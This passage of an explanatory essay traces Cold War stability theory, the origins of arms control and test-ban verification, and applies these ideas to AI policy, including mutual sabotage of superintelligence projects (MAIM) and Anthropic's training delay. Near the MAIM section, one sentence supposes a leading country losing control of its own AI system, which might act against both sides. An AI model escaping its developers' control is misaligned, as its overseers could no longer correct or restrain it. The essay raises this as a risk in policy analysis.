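- They can only strike or wait, with no chance to telephone, negotiate or move their weapons to safety.
- A first strike costs the same whether or not the enemy was about to attack.
- Peace costs nothing. If a country expected peace itself to cost it 20, through slow decline for instance, its threshold with exposed forces would fall from 60% to 50%.

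Schelling's paper contained two models, and Wilson shows that readers have mostly remembered the wrong one. In the first, each side had some chance of attacking against its better judgement. Schelling hoped to see the two chances push each other up, but either both sides attacked or neither did, depending on whether the chances started above a critical level. The illustration above works in much the same way.

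Schelling built a second model around warning systems. A more sensitive system detects more real attacks but also gives more false alarms, which raise the chance of attacking by mistake. Each side keeps adjusting its system to the danger it sees from the other. The result is stable if the product of the two sides' responses is less than 1.

Suppose each side raises its own chance of a mistaken attack by half a percentage point for every point the other's goes up. If one side's chance first rises by one point, the other's rises by half a point, which adds a quarter of a point to the first side's. The next round adds a sixteenth, and the first side's total rise settles at about 1.33 points. Each addition is 0.25 times the one before, which is the product of the two sides' response rates. If each side responded by 1.2 points instead, the product would be 1.44 and every round would be larger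 than the last.

### Which came first, the weapons or the theory

Wilson disputes the usual history, in which the strategists discovered stability by thinking about vulnerable weapons. Schelling had trained as an economist in the 1940s, when followers of John Maynard Keynes tested whether an economy was stable by asking if it would settle down after a shock, and he applied the same test to nuclear war. His 1958 paper did not distinguish first strikes from second strikes. It even suggested that both sides might give up their warning systems, the opposite of what RAND wanted.

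RAND had wanted protected bombers for years without calling them stabilising. Wilson traced the word through Wohlstetter's papers and found it absent from a talk in November 1957 but present in a lecture in May 1958, just after Schelling's paper had circulated at RAND. That September Wohlstetter wrote on a draft that "the balance is unstable", crossed out the last word, and then wrote that a "stable equilibrium" would take great ingenuity. The finished essay, *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), became perhaps the most famous in nuclear strategy. By December 1958 Schelling, now at RAND, was defining stability to mean that neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back. In Wilson's view, strategists had attached a respectable theory to policies they already favoured. His later book, *Strange Stability*, adds that the theory suited the institutions they worked for.

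Adler gives the ideas more credit, arguing that theories developed by American experts changed what leaders expected of nuclear war, spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the ABM Treaty.

The dates support Wilson on American bombers. Both the 1956 RAND report and the Gaither report came before Schelling's paper, so stability theory cannot explain why the strategists wanted protected forces. But RAND's earlier recommendations covered only American weapons. The theory added that Soviet weapons should be safe from attack too, which few in the Air Force had been asking for. Adler quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who wrote that most senior officers found such theories "odd", since they seemed to mean that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet nuclear forces or defend its own cities. Officers would not have found the theory odd if it had only justified what the military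 already wanted.

So Wilson is probably right about where the demand for protected weapons came from, while Adler's claim is more convincing for the limits on missile defence. A strategist could also use the theory to argue for more American submarines and ignore what it implied about Soviet ones. Wilson concedes that the theory may have made pre-emptive strikes less likely. Its origin in economics does not make it wrong, but there is no record of nuclear wars to test it against.

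### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known attempt to apply this reasoning to AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country about to build superintelligence alone would threaten every rival's security, and that rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the United States and China both understood this threat of sabotage, neither would try to build it. The possible attacks escalate from covert tampering to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities.

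MAIM's name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, which threatens a country's cities with retaliation if it attacks. Sabotage under MAIM would instead hit an AI project in a country that had attacked nobody, so it looks more like the first strike that Schelling and Wohlstetter wanted to make pointless.

Hiding missiles made the nuclear rivalry more stable, but hiding a data centre would undermine MAIM because the rival could no longer threaten it. A reader who defended the paper in the comments on a critical essay accepts this and says states should work to keep their AI projects vulnerable to one another. The closest nuclear parallel is the limit on missile defences, which deliberately left cities exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues also make this comparison.

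Critics doubt that the threat would be believable. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both continued at a slower pace.

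Sabotage could also provoke the war it is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide that an American lead in AI was less dangerous than risking nuclear retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would depend on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

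*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that a large enough prize weakens the threat further. For illustration, suppose a country racing for superintelligence loses 20, in chips and time, if sabotage succeeds, and gains 100 if its project succeeds. Racing is then worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 83%. If the project's success is worth 1,000, that chance has to exceed 98%, far more than sabotage that only slows a project down will achieve.

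There is also no agreement on what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects that this would take months to produce superintelligence and that rivals would be able to see it. Abecassis replies that this is about as late as anyone could act, and that developers would get there by small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. He would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful. It says a sabotage regime requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to disrupt it, and that governments could improve both abilities.

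The defenders' best reply is that these dangers exist whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that the race to superintelligence itself gives states a motive for conflict. They have a point. In September 2026 an American expert proposed military strikes on Chinese data centres to prevent a Chinese breakthrough, according to WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German news report. But this was a proposal for one country to attack another, which is not yet a stable system of deterrence. In Schelling's terms, MAIM's defenders have shown that the fear is mutual, but they still have to show that it stabilizes.

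Whether this kind of stability is possible with AI depends largely on whether AI has an equivalent of the second strike. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a country could count on retaliating after an attack by a much more advanced AI. They also suggest that a country that lost the race to superintelligence might harden its nuclear forces well enough to keep them working. If so, it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, and superintelligence would give its owner much less power over other countries.

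Several RAND researchers have moved in this direction. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr wrote an early commentary on MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mueller and Mazarr have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws directly on what calmed the nuclear rivalry, and proposes making the United States resilient enough that a rival's breakthrough would not be a disaster.

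In the earlier illustration, being overtaken in AI does a country 100 units of harm, and sabotaging the leader does it 60 because the leader hits back. The country therefore attacks once it thinks its chance of being overtaken is above 60%. Nuclear strategists sought to increase the harm an attacker would suffer, whereas resilience would reduce the harm of being overtaken. If that harm were only 50, sabotage would do the country more harm than good, even if it were certain to lose the race without it.

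This seems a better application of the 1950s idea than MAIM, because it removes a reason to attack instead of relying on the threat of attack. Its weakness is that a government would have to trust its defences against a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, whereas Wohlstetter could calculate what a known bomb would do to a known hangar. It also offers less help if the leading country loses control of its own system. Nuclear strategists never had to plan for a weapon that might act against both sides, because a missile in a silo will not launch itself.

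## Arms control as an alternative to disarmament

Stability theory implied that cutting weapons could make a first strike more tempting, which would make the number of weapons a poor measure of progress. By 1960 American strategists wanted a name for agreements that made war less likely, whether or not anyone gave up weapons. They chose "arms control", which people had until then used loosely for almost any limit on weapons.

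Schelling and Halperin gave the term its standard definition in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). It covers all military cooperation between potential enemies that serves any of three aims:

- making war less likely
- limiting the scope and violence of a war that happens anyway
- cutting the political and economic costs of preparing for war

Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons as an end in itself. A disarmer judges a treaty by the weapons it removes, while Schelling and Halperin judged it by how both governments would behave in a crisis. They treated disarmament as one tool among several and supported reducing weapons when this served one of their aims. But they named no final state, such as a world without weapons, as the goal of arms control. *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), by the analyst Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk, quotes them as writing that the aims of arms control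 and of military strategy "should be substantially the same", which many people who had campaigned against the bomb since 1945 could not accept.

### Oppenheimer's panel, 1952 to 1953

Eight years earlier, American officials still called the subject disarmament and had almost stopped believing in it. In April 1952 Acheson, by then Secretary of State, appointed a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament to advise on American policy at the United Nations. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list its five members as Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, Dartmouth College president John Dickey, and Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Oppenheimer became chairman, and McGeorge Bundy, then a young professor at Harvard, was secretary.

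The panel first proposed that the United States postpone the hydrogen bomb test it had planned for 1 November 1952. It hoped that the United States and the Soviet Union might both agree never to test one. Each could detect so large an explosion from outside the other's territory, so neither would have to admit inspectors. A successful American test would prove to Soviet scientists that the bomb was possible. The panel also thought the United States could safely wait, because it had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union.

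This was arms control in the later sense, since it would have restrained both rivals without removing any weapons. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's planning staff, objected that the Soviet Union would use the pause to catch up and then test. He added that detection from a distance might not always work.

The panel's members were unsure whether to put anything in writing. A memorandum of 5 September at the Truman Library (1952) records that Oppenheimer and Dickey wanted to ask Acheson whether they should report at all, because they feared newspaper columnists would keep prying until they got the story. Five days later, a State Department paper printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952) said the department would not want to appear to suppress the panel's report. In October, Acheson and the Secretary of Defense dismissed the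 proposal in the National Security Council, and the test went ahead on the planned date.

The panel's final report, in January 1953, predicted that both countries would have thousands of nuclear weapons. The American lead would then matter little, because the Soviet Union could do terrible damage however many more weapons the United States built. The panel thought such a world might have a "strange stability" because leaders would know that nuclear war was suicide, but they would have to decide against war in every crisis. The panel saw little chance of an agreement on weapons. It advised the government to withdraw from the UN's disarmament debates, which it thought relied on slogans, and to improve communication with Moscow.

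President Eisenhower liked a different recommendation, that the government be more candid with Americans about nuclear danger. His staff planned a series of broadcasts, dropped them, and turned to a proposal for sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Meanwhile, his defence policy relied increasingly on nuclear weapons, and the report stayed secret.

The panel had therefore worked out several parts of what became arms control. It saw that mutual danger might restrain both governments, and it had designed a limit that each could check from its own territory. But it had no general argument for cooperating with an enemy it did not trust, and little to propose in place of the disarmament talks it had given up on.

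### Two projects in Cambridge

Bundy (1952), in *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy*, sent out the minutes of the panel's June meeting on the letterhead of an MIT research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts. By the end of the decade, Harvard and MIT had become the main centres for the study of arms control. Wiesner recalled that seminars had met around Boston for two years and found almost nothing to read. Hardly anyone had worked on arms control, so even the classified literature had little on it. He did not blame secrecy, because military secrets reached the newspapers all the time.

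The American Academy of Arts and Sciences sponsored two projects in 1960 that later accounts tend to treat as one. One was *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of its journal, *Daedalus*. The journal's editor, the physicist Gerald Holton, put Wiesner in charge of a planning board and made Donald Brennan, a mathematician at an MIT defence laboratory, guest editor. A Wisconsin foundation funded the project. The contributors circulated drafts, and on 20 and 21 May most of them joined about forty other specialists for a closed meeting at the Academy. Several substantially rewrote their essays afterwards.

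Wohlstetter and Nitze took part in that conference. Nitze and Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official who helped with the issue, had sat in on a meeting with Oppenheimer's panel in 1952. Holton chose authors to represent American views because he thought any treaty would have to satisfy American policy advisers and the Senate. This was practical, but it left the founding handbook on cooperating with the Soviet Union without a Soviet contributor.

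The other project was the Academy's summer study, whose participants included Schelling, Halperin, Bethe, Brennan and Wiesner. Krepon reprints parts of the study's little-known collected papers in *Endless Summer* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). In one paper, John Phelps warned that complete disarmament might produce a situation "over which we would have little control", but he also doubted that a continuing arms race would become stable by itself. He wanted both sides to have forces that could survive an attack and punish the attacker.

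Schelling told the same group that the kind of weapon affects whether an arms race ends. A country that wants to destroy its enemy's missiles needs more of its own each time the enemy builds one. A country that only wants to retaliate needs enough surviving weapons to do unacceptable damage to the enemy's cities, and that number does not rise when the enemy builds more missiles. Two countries that only want to retaliate may therefore stop building, even without a treaty.

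The contributors had already argued over drafts of the *Daedalus* essays in May, before the summer discussions to which Krepon traces them. Brennan expanded the issue into a book, *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security* (1961). Halperin, then in his early twenties, wanted a primer that covered the whole subject instead of detailed essays on its parts, and he badgered Schelling until they wrote one together. A joint Harvard-MIT faculty seminar kept the discussion going through the academic year.

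The new vocabulary took time to spread. In an April 1961 article, one of the papers that Szilard and Gomer (1962) exchanged, Robert Gomer, a scientist at Chicago, used "arms control" and "disarmament" as if they meant the same thing. He proposed that both superpowers give up their nuclear weapons and leave deterrence to a neutral country such as Switzerland. That country would hold American-supplied missiles aimed at the Soviet Union and Soviet-supplied missiles aimed at the United States. Gomer thought the plan was logically sound but that no government would adopt it.

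### Hedley Bull and the London institute

British writers reached a similar position by a different route. Politicians, churchmen, journalists and retired officers had founded the Institute for Strategic Studies in London in 1958, partly out of moral unease about nuclear strategy. Hedley Bull, a young Australian who taught at the London School of Economics, wrote *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961) for the institute after a study group there discussed the subject. He had been an assistant to Philip Noel-Baker, the Labour politician who won the 1959 Nobel Peace Prize for his work on disarmament, and the book reads in part as an argument with him.

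Bull defined arms control as restraint that countries exercise internationally over their armaments policy, whether over the number or type of weapons, where they put them or how they use them. Unlike Schelling and Halperin's definition, his doesn't include a purpose, so a treaty that made war more likely would still be arms control, though bad arms control. This makes his definition easier to apply, because nobody has to predict a treaty's effects before classifying it.

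Bull was also more doubtful than the Americans that experts could treat the problem as technical. Countries arm because they have political quarrels, and he thought no arrangement of missiles would last if those quarrels grew worse.

### Three hard cases

Suppose each superpower replaces 200 bombers on open airfields with 300 missiles on submarines. The total rises by half, but the weapons are better protected, so neither side can hope to win by striking first. Brennan, in Daedalus, saw nothing in the idea of arms control to rule out an increase of this kind. But arms control requires cooperation, so building the submarines counts only if a government does it partly to encourage its rival to do the same. The rival cannot see that intention by looking at a submarine. Schelling admitted that the Russians might misread it, so he wanted the American government to explain its reasoning openly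 in its budget debates, where the Russians would hear it.

The contributors disagreed about whether a unilateral step counted as arms control. Robert Bowie, the director of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, defined arms control as agreement among several powers. Brennan included cooperation that was "tacit, partial, nebulous, or even grudging", though he noted that many colleagues would not. Schelling's best example of tacit cooperation was the pause in nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing late in 1958 without signing anything, and each probably expected that the others would start again if it did. Schelling thought the same expectation would also be the main thing keeping countries to a signed treaty.

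The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who contributed the case for unilateral disarmament, took from the psychologist Charles Osgood a set of conditions for a useful first move. The move should put the country at some disadvantage without crippling it, and the rival should be able to see that it reduces a threat. The government should announce it in advance and leave the rival an obvious way to respond, without demanding a promise first. By this standard, one country can begin arms control alone, but it becomes cooperation only if the rival responds. The testing pause shows that informal restraint can last for years but can also end easily. It held for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

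A communications link between two capitals is plainly arms control by Schelling and Halperin's definition, because the two governments cooperate to avoid a war by mistake. It is not disarmament, because it removes no weapons, and it fits Bull's definition badly, because it restrains no one. Schelling also suggested stationing Soviet observers around the United States before any crisis, with their own channels home, so that they could report within hours that an alarm was false. Washington and Moscow set up their direct link in 1963.

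The problem is harder when the aims conflict. Schelling asked whether Americans should welcome a ban on "dirty" bombs, which produce heavy fallout. A ban would make war less horrible but might weaken deterrence. Fallout works slowly, so it is of little use to an attacker trying to prevent retaliation but very useful to a country threatening to retaliate. The definition gives no rule for choosing between making war less likely and making it less destructive, and the Cambridge group mostly put preventing war first.

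Saving money was the last of arms control's aims. Brennan expected arms control to cost more than existing policy because inspection would be expensive. Schelling saw one way it might save money, which was by letting rivals know how many missiles the other had. If each country feels safe as long as its rival has fewer than twice as many missiles, both can stop at a modest level when they know the true numbers. Without that knowledge, each has to build against its worst-case estimate of the other's arsenal. At the time, the United States was worried about a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, which turned out not to exist.

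### Dissent within the issue

Teller agreed with the strategists that the United States needed a force able to survive an attack, but he thought this was a reason to oppose the test ban they favoured. He argued in Daedalus that further tests would produce lighter warheads, which would fit on smaller and more mobile missiles, so a protected force would cost a fraction as much. He added that a ban would bind only the governments that kept their word. Teller blamed the Second World War on "an uncontrolled race for disarmament" among peaceful countries. He preferred to work towards ending scientific secrecy everywhere, as Bohr had wanted, though he conceded that this would require the Soviet Union to stop being a police state.

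His point about warheads is serious because it shows that two people can accept the same theory of stability and draw opposite conclusions about a treaty. Schelling acknowledged this when he called the effect of further testing on stability "by no means obvious" and complained that the public had hardly discussed it.

Herman Kahn, a hard-headed RAND strategist, doubted that stability would last. He compared a world with many nuclear powers to a ball balanced on top of a cup. Small pushes do not dislodge the ball, so an analyst who considers only the likely pushes will call it safe, but given enough time an unlikely push will knock it off. Kahn wrote that many who had studied the problem thought only an international agency with an effective monopoly of force could provide reliable stability, which was close to the hope of 1946. He also warned that weapons were changing faster than anyone's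 understanding of them, so governments would be negotiating over weapons they did not yet know how to think about.

Wiesner still wanted a comprehensive scheme leading to deep reductions, and he thought it might be easier to negotiate than a series of small measures. Governments that know the final goal need not balance every step so finely. Adequate inspection for one small treaty might also expose nearly as many secrets as inspection for a large one.

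### Did arms control make the arms race respectable?

Disarmers accused the new school of teaching governments to live with weapons they ought to abolish. Fromm thought it was close to madness to discuss calmly whether a third or two-thirds of a population would die. Even if deterrence worked, he argued, people who lived for years under the threat of destruction would become callous and lose the freedom the weapons were supposed to protect. He accepted that neither superpower would disarm alone in the near future, but he thought that seriously considering unilateral disarmament might break habits of thought that had stalled every negotiation.

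Brennan replied to the more conventional disarmers, naming Noel-Baker. He wrote that abolishing war was a fine goal, but that it would take either a change in national outlook that nobody knew how to produce or peaceful machinery for settling every serious dispute, including those between Israel and the Arab states and between the two Koreas. He argued that either would take a long time, and that avoiding a nuclear war in the meantime was worthwhile.

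Schelling granted that stable deterrence was a "poor second best" to a peaceful, disarmed world. But he accused his critics of a double standard. If governments were wise enough to disarm completely and never rearm, he argued, they might also be wise enough to keep weapons and not use them. He added that governments in a disarmed world would be nervous, because a few hidden weapons matter most when nobody else has any.

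This reply overlooks how much time leaders would have to notice a mistake. Oppenheimer's panel had pointed out that leaders with nuclear weapons must decide against using them every time. Leaders in a disarmed world would also have to keep deciding not to rearm, but they would have months to catch an error, while a government facing a missile attack has minutes. Schelling's stronger argument was that nobody knew how to reach that world. Since 1946 the American and Soviet governments had each offered disarmament plans that they expected the other to refuse.

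The disarmers were right that the definition sets no limit on the number of weapons, since a large protected force can be as stable as a small one. The world had roughly 20,000 nuclear warheads in 1960 and about 70,000 in 1986, and for much of that time arms control was official US policy. It would be unfair to blame Schelling for the growth, because his reasoning about retaliatory forces suggested that both sides could stop much sooner. Still, a government that wanted more weapons could argue that they improved stability, whereas a commitment to disarmament would have given it no such justification.

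### Which steps on AI count

The definition of arms control applies to AI more easily than international control does, because it doesn't require an international authority or ownership of anything. To meet the definition, a measure must involve cooperation between rivals and have a military purpose, and many measures that people call arms control for AI lack one or the other.

| Step | Arms control? | Reason |
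|---|---|---|
| US limits on selling advanced chips to China | No | They are meant to hold a rival back without its cooperation |
| A national law making AI companies publish safety plans | No | A government is regulating its own companies |
| Making the United States resilient to a rival's AI breakthrough | Only if the rival is meant to respond | Like a submarine programme, it may be ordinary defence |
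| An American-Chinese line for reporting AI accidents | Yes, if it is meant to prevent a military clash | It works like the link between Washington and Moscow |
| An agreement to keep military AI projects visible to each other | Yes | It lowers the chance of an attack based on a wrong guess |

The clearest existing case is from 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up a weapon or accepted inspections, but the affirmation still met Schelling and Halperin's requirements for arms control, because two rivals had endorsed the same military restraint to make an accidental war less likely.

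It is unclear how much the statement restrains anyone. The United States had already adopted the rule in 2022, so it gave up nothing by agreeing. Schelling thought informal limits lasted best when they were simple and absolute. "No nuclear weapons", for example, is easier to keep than "none above a certain size". The rule that a human decides is simple in this way. But Schelling's examples were mostly of conduct that the other side could observe, such as bombers staying behind a line on the map, and neither the United States nor China can observe the other's command system. The rule also allows a president to have only ten minutes to act on a warning assembled by an AI system, because the president would still be formally in control.

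Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn this broad principle into operational safeguards. These might, for instance, bar AI from judging that an attack has begun, or require a second source of warning that does not depend on the same software. The lawyer Roger Fisher took nearly the opposite view at the 1960 summer study. He noted that laws against disorderly conduct work better because they are deliberately vague, and that restraints which most countries observe can become custom. But people who witness disorderly conduct can agree that someone has gone too far, while outsiders cannot see what a command system does, so the case for precise safeguards is stronger here.

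Timing is a further difficulty. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, 2026) argues that governments, AI companies and security experts must shape the technology together before today's choices limit what they can do later. But the technology may change before an agreement is reached, a risk Schelling saw with missiles and satellites. By the time two governments agreed to allow a satellite because it gave warning of attack, he wrote, it might have become a way of choosing targets. AI systems change faster than satellites did, which favours rules about use, such as who may order a launch. Rules about particular kinds of model could be out of date before anyone signed them.

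Anthropic's recent delay is a harder case. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. Smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

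This resembles the first moves that Osgood described, since it was public, it disadvantaged the company without crippling it, and competitors could respond with their own delays. Strictly speaking, it is not arms control, because Anthropic is a company, its closest rivals are other companies, and it would have reason to improve its security even without competitors.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. A small effect would be expected when one company pauses part of its work and its competitors carry on. The estimate is evidence against the delay as a way of slowing AI by itself, but weaker evidence against its value as a first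 step, because the testing pause of 1958 would also have achieved little if only one country had stopped. If the other leading developers also delayed their large training runs by six weeks, the postponement could be much longer, but each of them would want to know that the others had stopped.

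## Verification: what can be checked, and how much is enough

Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. In 1946, the State Department's consultants argued that inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would have to follow uranium through every stage of a national industry. Governments returned to inspection in the late 1950s with the narrower aim of detecting nuclear explosions.

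Answering it can take three steps. An instrument has to detect an event, such as a tremor in the ground. An analyst then has to identify the tremor as an explosion, since most tremors are earthquakes. To prove a violation, the accuser needs evidence that other governments will accept, such as radioactive material from the site. A network can be good at detection and poor at identification. Lay, in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, described an American system that could detect underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more with a certainty of 90% to 100% but could not identify them as nuclear. (A kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

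### The Geneva experts

In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada and the first nuclear explosion whose radioactive products all stayed underground. When experts met the following summer to design a monitoring system, Rainier was still the only underground nuclear test whose tremors they could study.

Early in 1958 Killian, who now led the President's science advisers, had appointed a panel under Hans Bethe to prepare the American position. The panel reported in April that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, backed by mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. It added that a test ban would carry small risks for the United States and large political advantages. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the test-ban science, points out that the panel made this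 political judgement without any diplomats or political scientists. Teller complained that the panel had ignored deliberate cheating.

Eisenhower and Khrushchev then agreed to a technical conference. The Soviet side thought a ban was coming and the experts would settle its details, but the Americans thought the experts would find out whether a ban was feasible. The Soviet delegation therefore included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, while the State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

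The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Its members agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the oceans, using sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. At a distance, a deep underground explosion can be detected only by its seismic waves. To distinguish one from an earthquake, the experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations.

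| Proposal | Stations on land | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Enough to hear explosions in the air, with existing earthquake stations covering the ground |
| American calculation | About 650 | Enough to identify 90% of underground events of one kiloton or more |
| British, which the conference adopted | 160 to 170, plus about 10 ships | Enough to identify 90% of underground events of five kilotons or more |

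Each post might need about 30 specialists, according to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for American intelligence officers. The network would detect underground explosions of one kiloton but could distinguish only a small percentage of them from earthquakes. Every year it would leave 20 to 100 events of five kilotons or more unidentified. Inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (1958). They would look for fresh tunnels and mine shafts, and might have to drill many hundreds of feet for proof.

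A week after the conference ended, the UN published the experts' conclusions as the *Report of the Conference of Experts* (1958). The Soviet delegates had made real concessions, including letting Soviet aircraft with foreign observers on board collect debris over Soviet territory. But the experts had not settled who would order an inspection. The West wanted every unidentified event inspected, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

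### How the agreement came apart

Formal negotiations began on 31 October 1958. That month the United States had carried out more underground tests, Hardtack II, and two of the eight explosions produced useful seismic data. On 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate told Tsarapkin that the Geneva network would identify 90% of events only above about 20 kilotons, not five.

The new data suggested that an explosion of a given size made a weaker tremor than the experts had thought. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so many more earthquakes would look like bombs. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, with 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China.

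Then Albert Latter of RAND presented the theory of decoupling, the method of muffling explosions that Bethe and Teller argued about. In a large enough cavity, the rock springs back instead of cracking, and much less energy escapes as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, which would make a 30-kiloton bomb look like one of 100 tons. An official panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Bethe, who wanted a test ban, joined Latter in presenting the theory to the Soviet delegates. He recalled that they seemed stunned that anyone thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. They asked why a government that was serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

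The Soviet side had some good technical objections. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the two explosions were calibrated well enough to measure their strength. The Americans had also averaged in readings from 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where the structure of the earth's interior weakens seismic waves, and this lowered their estimates.

### How many inspections would deter a cheat

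In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75 and to inspect about 30% of unidentified seismic events, which it expected to mean 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. Moscow accepted the threshold if everyone also suspended smaller tests, but it wanted governments to settle the number of visits politically. It later offered three. After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy asked for eight to ten, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

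Suppose stations record 100 unidentified tremors a year, inspectors visit a random sample of the sites, and a visit to the site of a secret test always exposes it.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

With seven visits and ten secret tests, the first visit has a 90 in 100 chance of missing, the second 89 in 99, and so on to 84 in 94 for the seventh. Multiplying these gives a 47% chance that every visit misses.

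Better seismographs could improve the chance of catching a secret test as much as more visits could. By August 1962, American research suggested that only 10 to 15 seismic events a year above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union would remain unidentified. If there were 15, seven visits would give inspectors a 47% chance of catching a single secret test, instead of 7%.

The assumption that a visit always exposes a test is optimistic. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history of the negotiations, report that Swedish scientists doubted inspectors would find any debris, and that American scientists increasingly agreed. If a visit to the site of a real test exposes it only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of ten tests with seven visits falls from 53% to 30%.

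Whether such odds deter a government depends on what it could gain by cheating and lose if caught. At a 7% chance of detection, one secret test is worth the risk unless the penalty is about 13 times the value of the test. Over a series of ten, the chance of getting caught is about even, so a penalty roughly equal to the value of the whole series is enough. Modest inspection therefore works better against a weapons programme than against a single test. But a panel led by Paul Nitze, by then at the Pentagon, concluded in 1962 that the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapons development with tests too small to detect.

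The penalty for a violation was also uncertain. According to Jacobson and Stein, the Indian and Swedish delegations concluded that the other side could respond only by resuming its own tests. That threat deters only a government that values the treaty. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, did not expect inspectors to force their way into a country. He still wanted inspections to be compulsory because, if a government could lawfully turn inspectors away, the side that left the treaty in protest would appear to have broken it.

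### What the 1963 treaty left out

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided this quarrel by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could watch for explosions with its own instruments. It set up no inspections or international control body. Kennedy's envoy had tried again in Moscow for a complete ban, but gave up within days.

The dispute over inspections was only part of the reason the treaty allowed underground tests. Many members of Congress opposed a complete ban, and Kennedy might not have won enough votes in the Senate even if he and Moscow had agreed on a number of inspections. The American military chiefs supported the limited treaty on condition that underground testing continued. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

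Those tests produced the data that the experts of 1958 had lacked. Richards and Zavales report that the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that look like five-kiloton explosions is approximately zero a year, not 100 to 500. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated how well a network could detect them. He had also used a formula from Nevada to convert between the strength of a tremor and the size of a bomb:

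- Romney's formula for Nevada: magnitude = 3.9 + 0.67 × log(kilotons)
- A later formula for the main Soviet test site: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log(kilotons)

At magnitude 4.75, the first formula gives about 19 kilotons and the second about 2.5. The threshold Moscow accepted in 1960 would therefore have restricted Soviet testing much more than the Americans realised.

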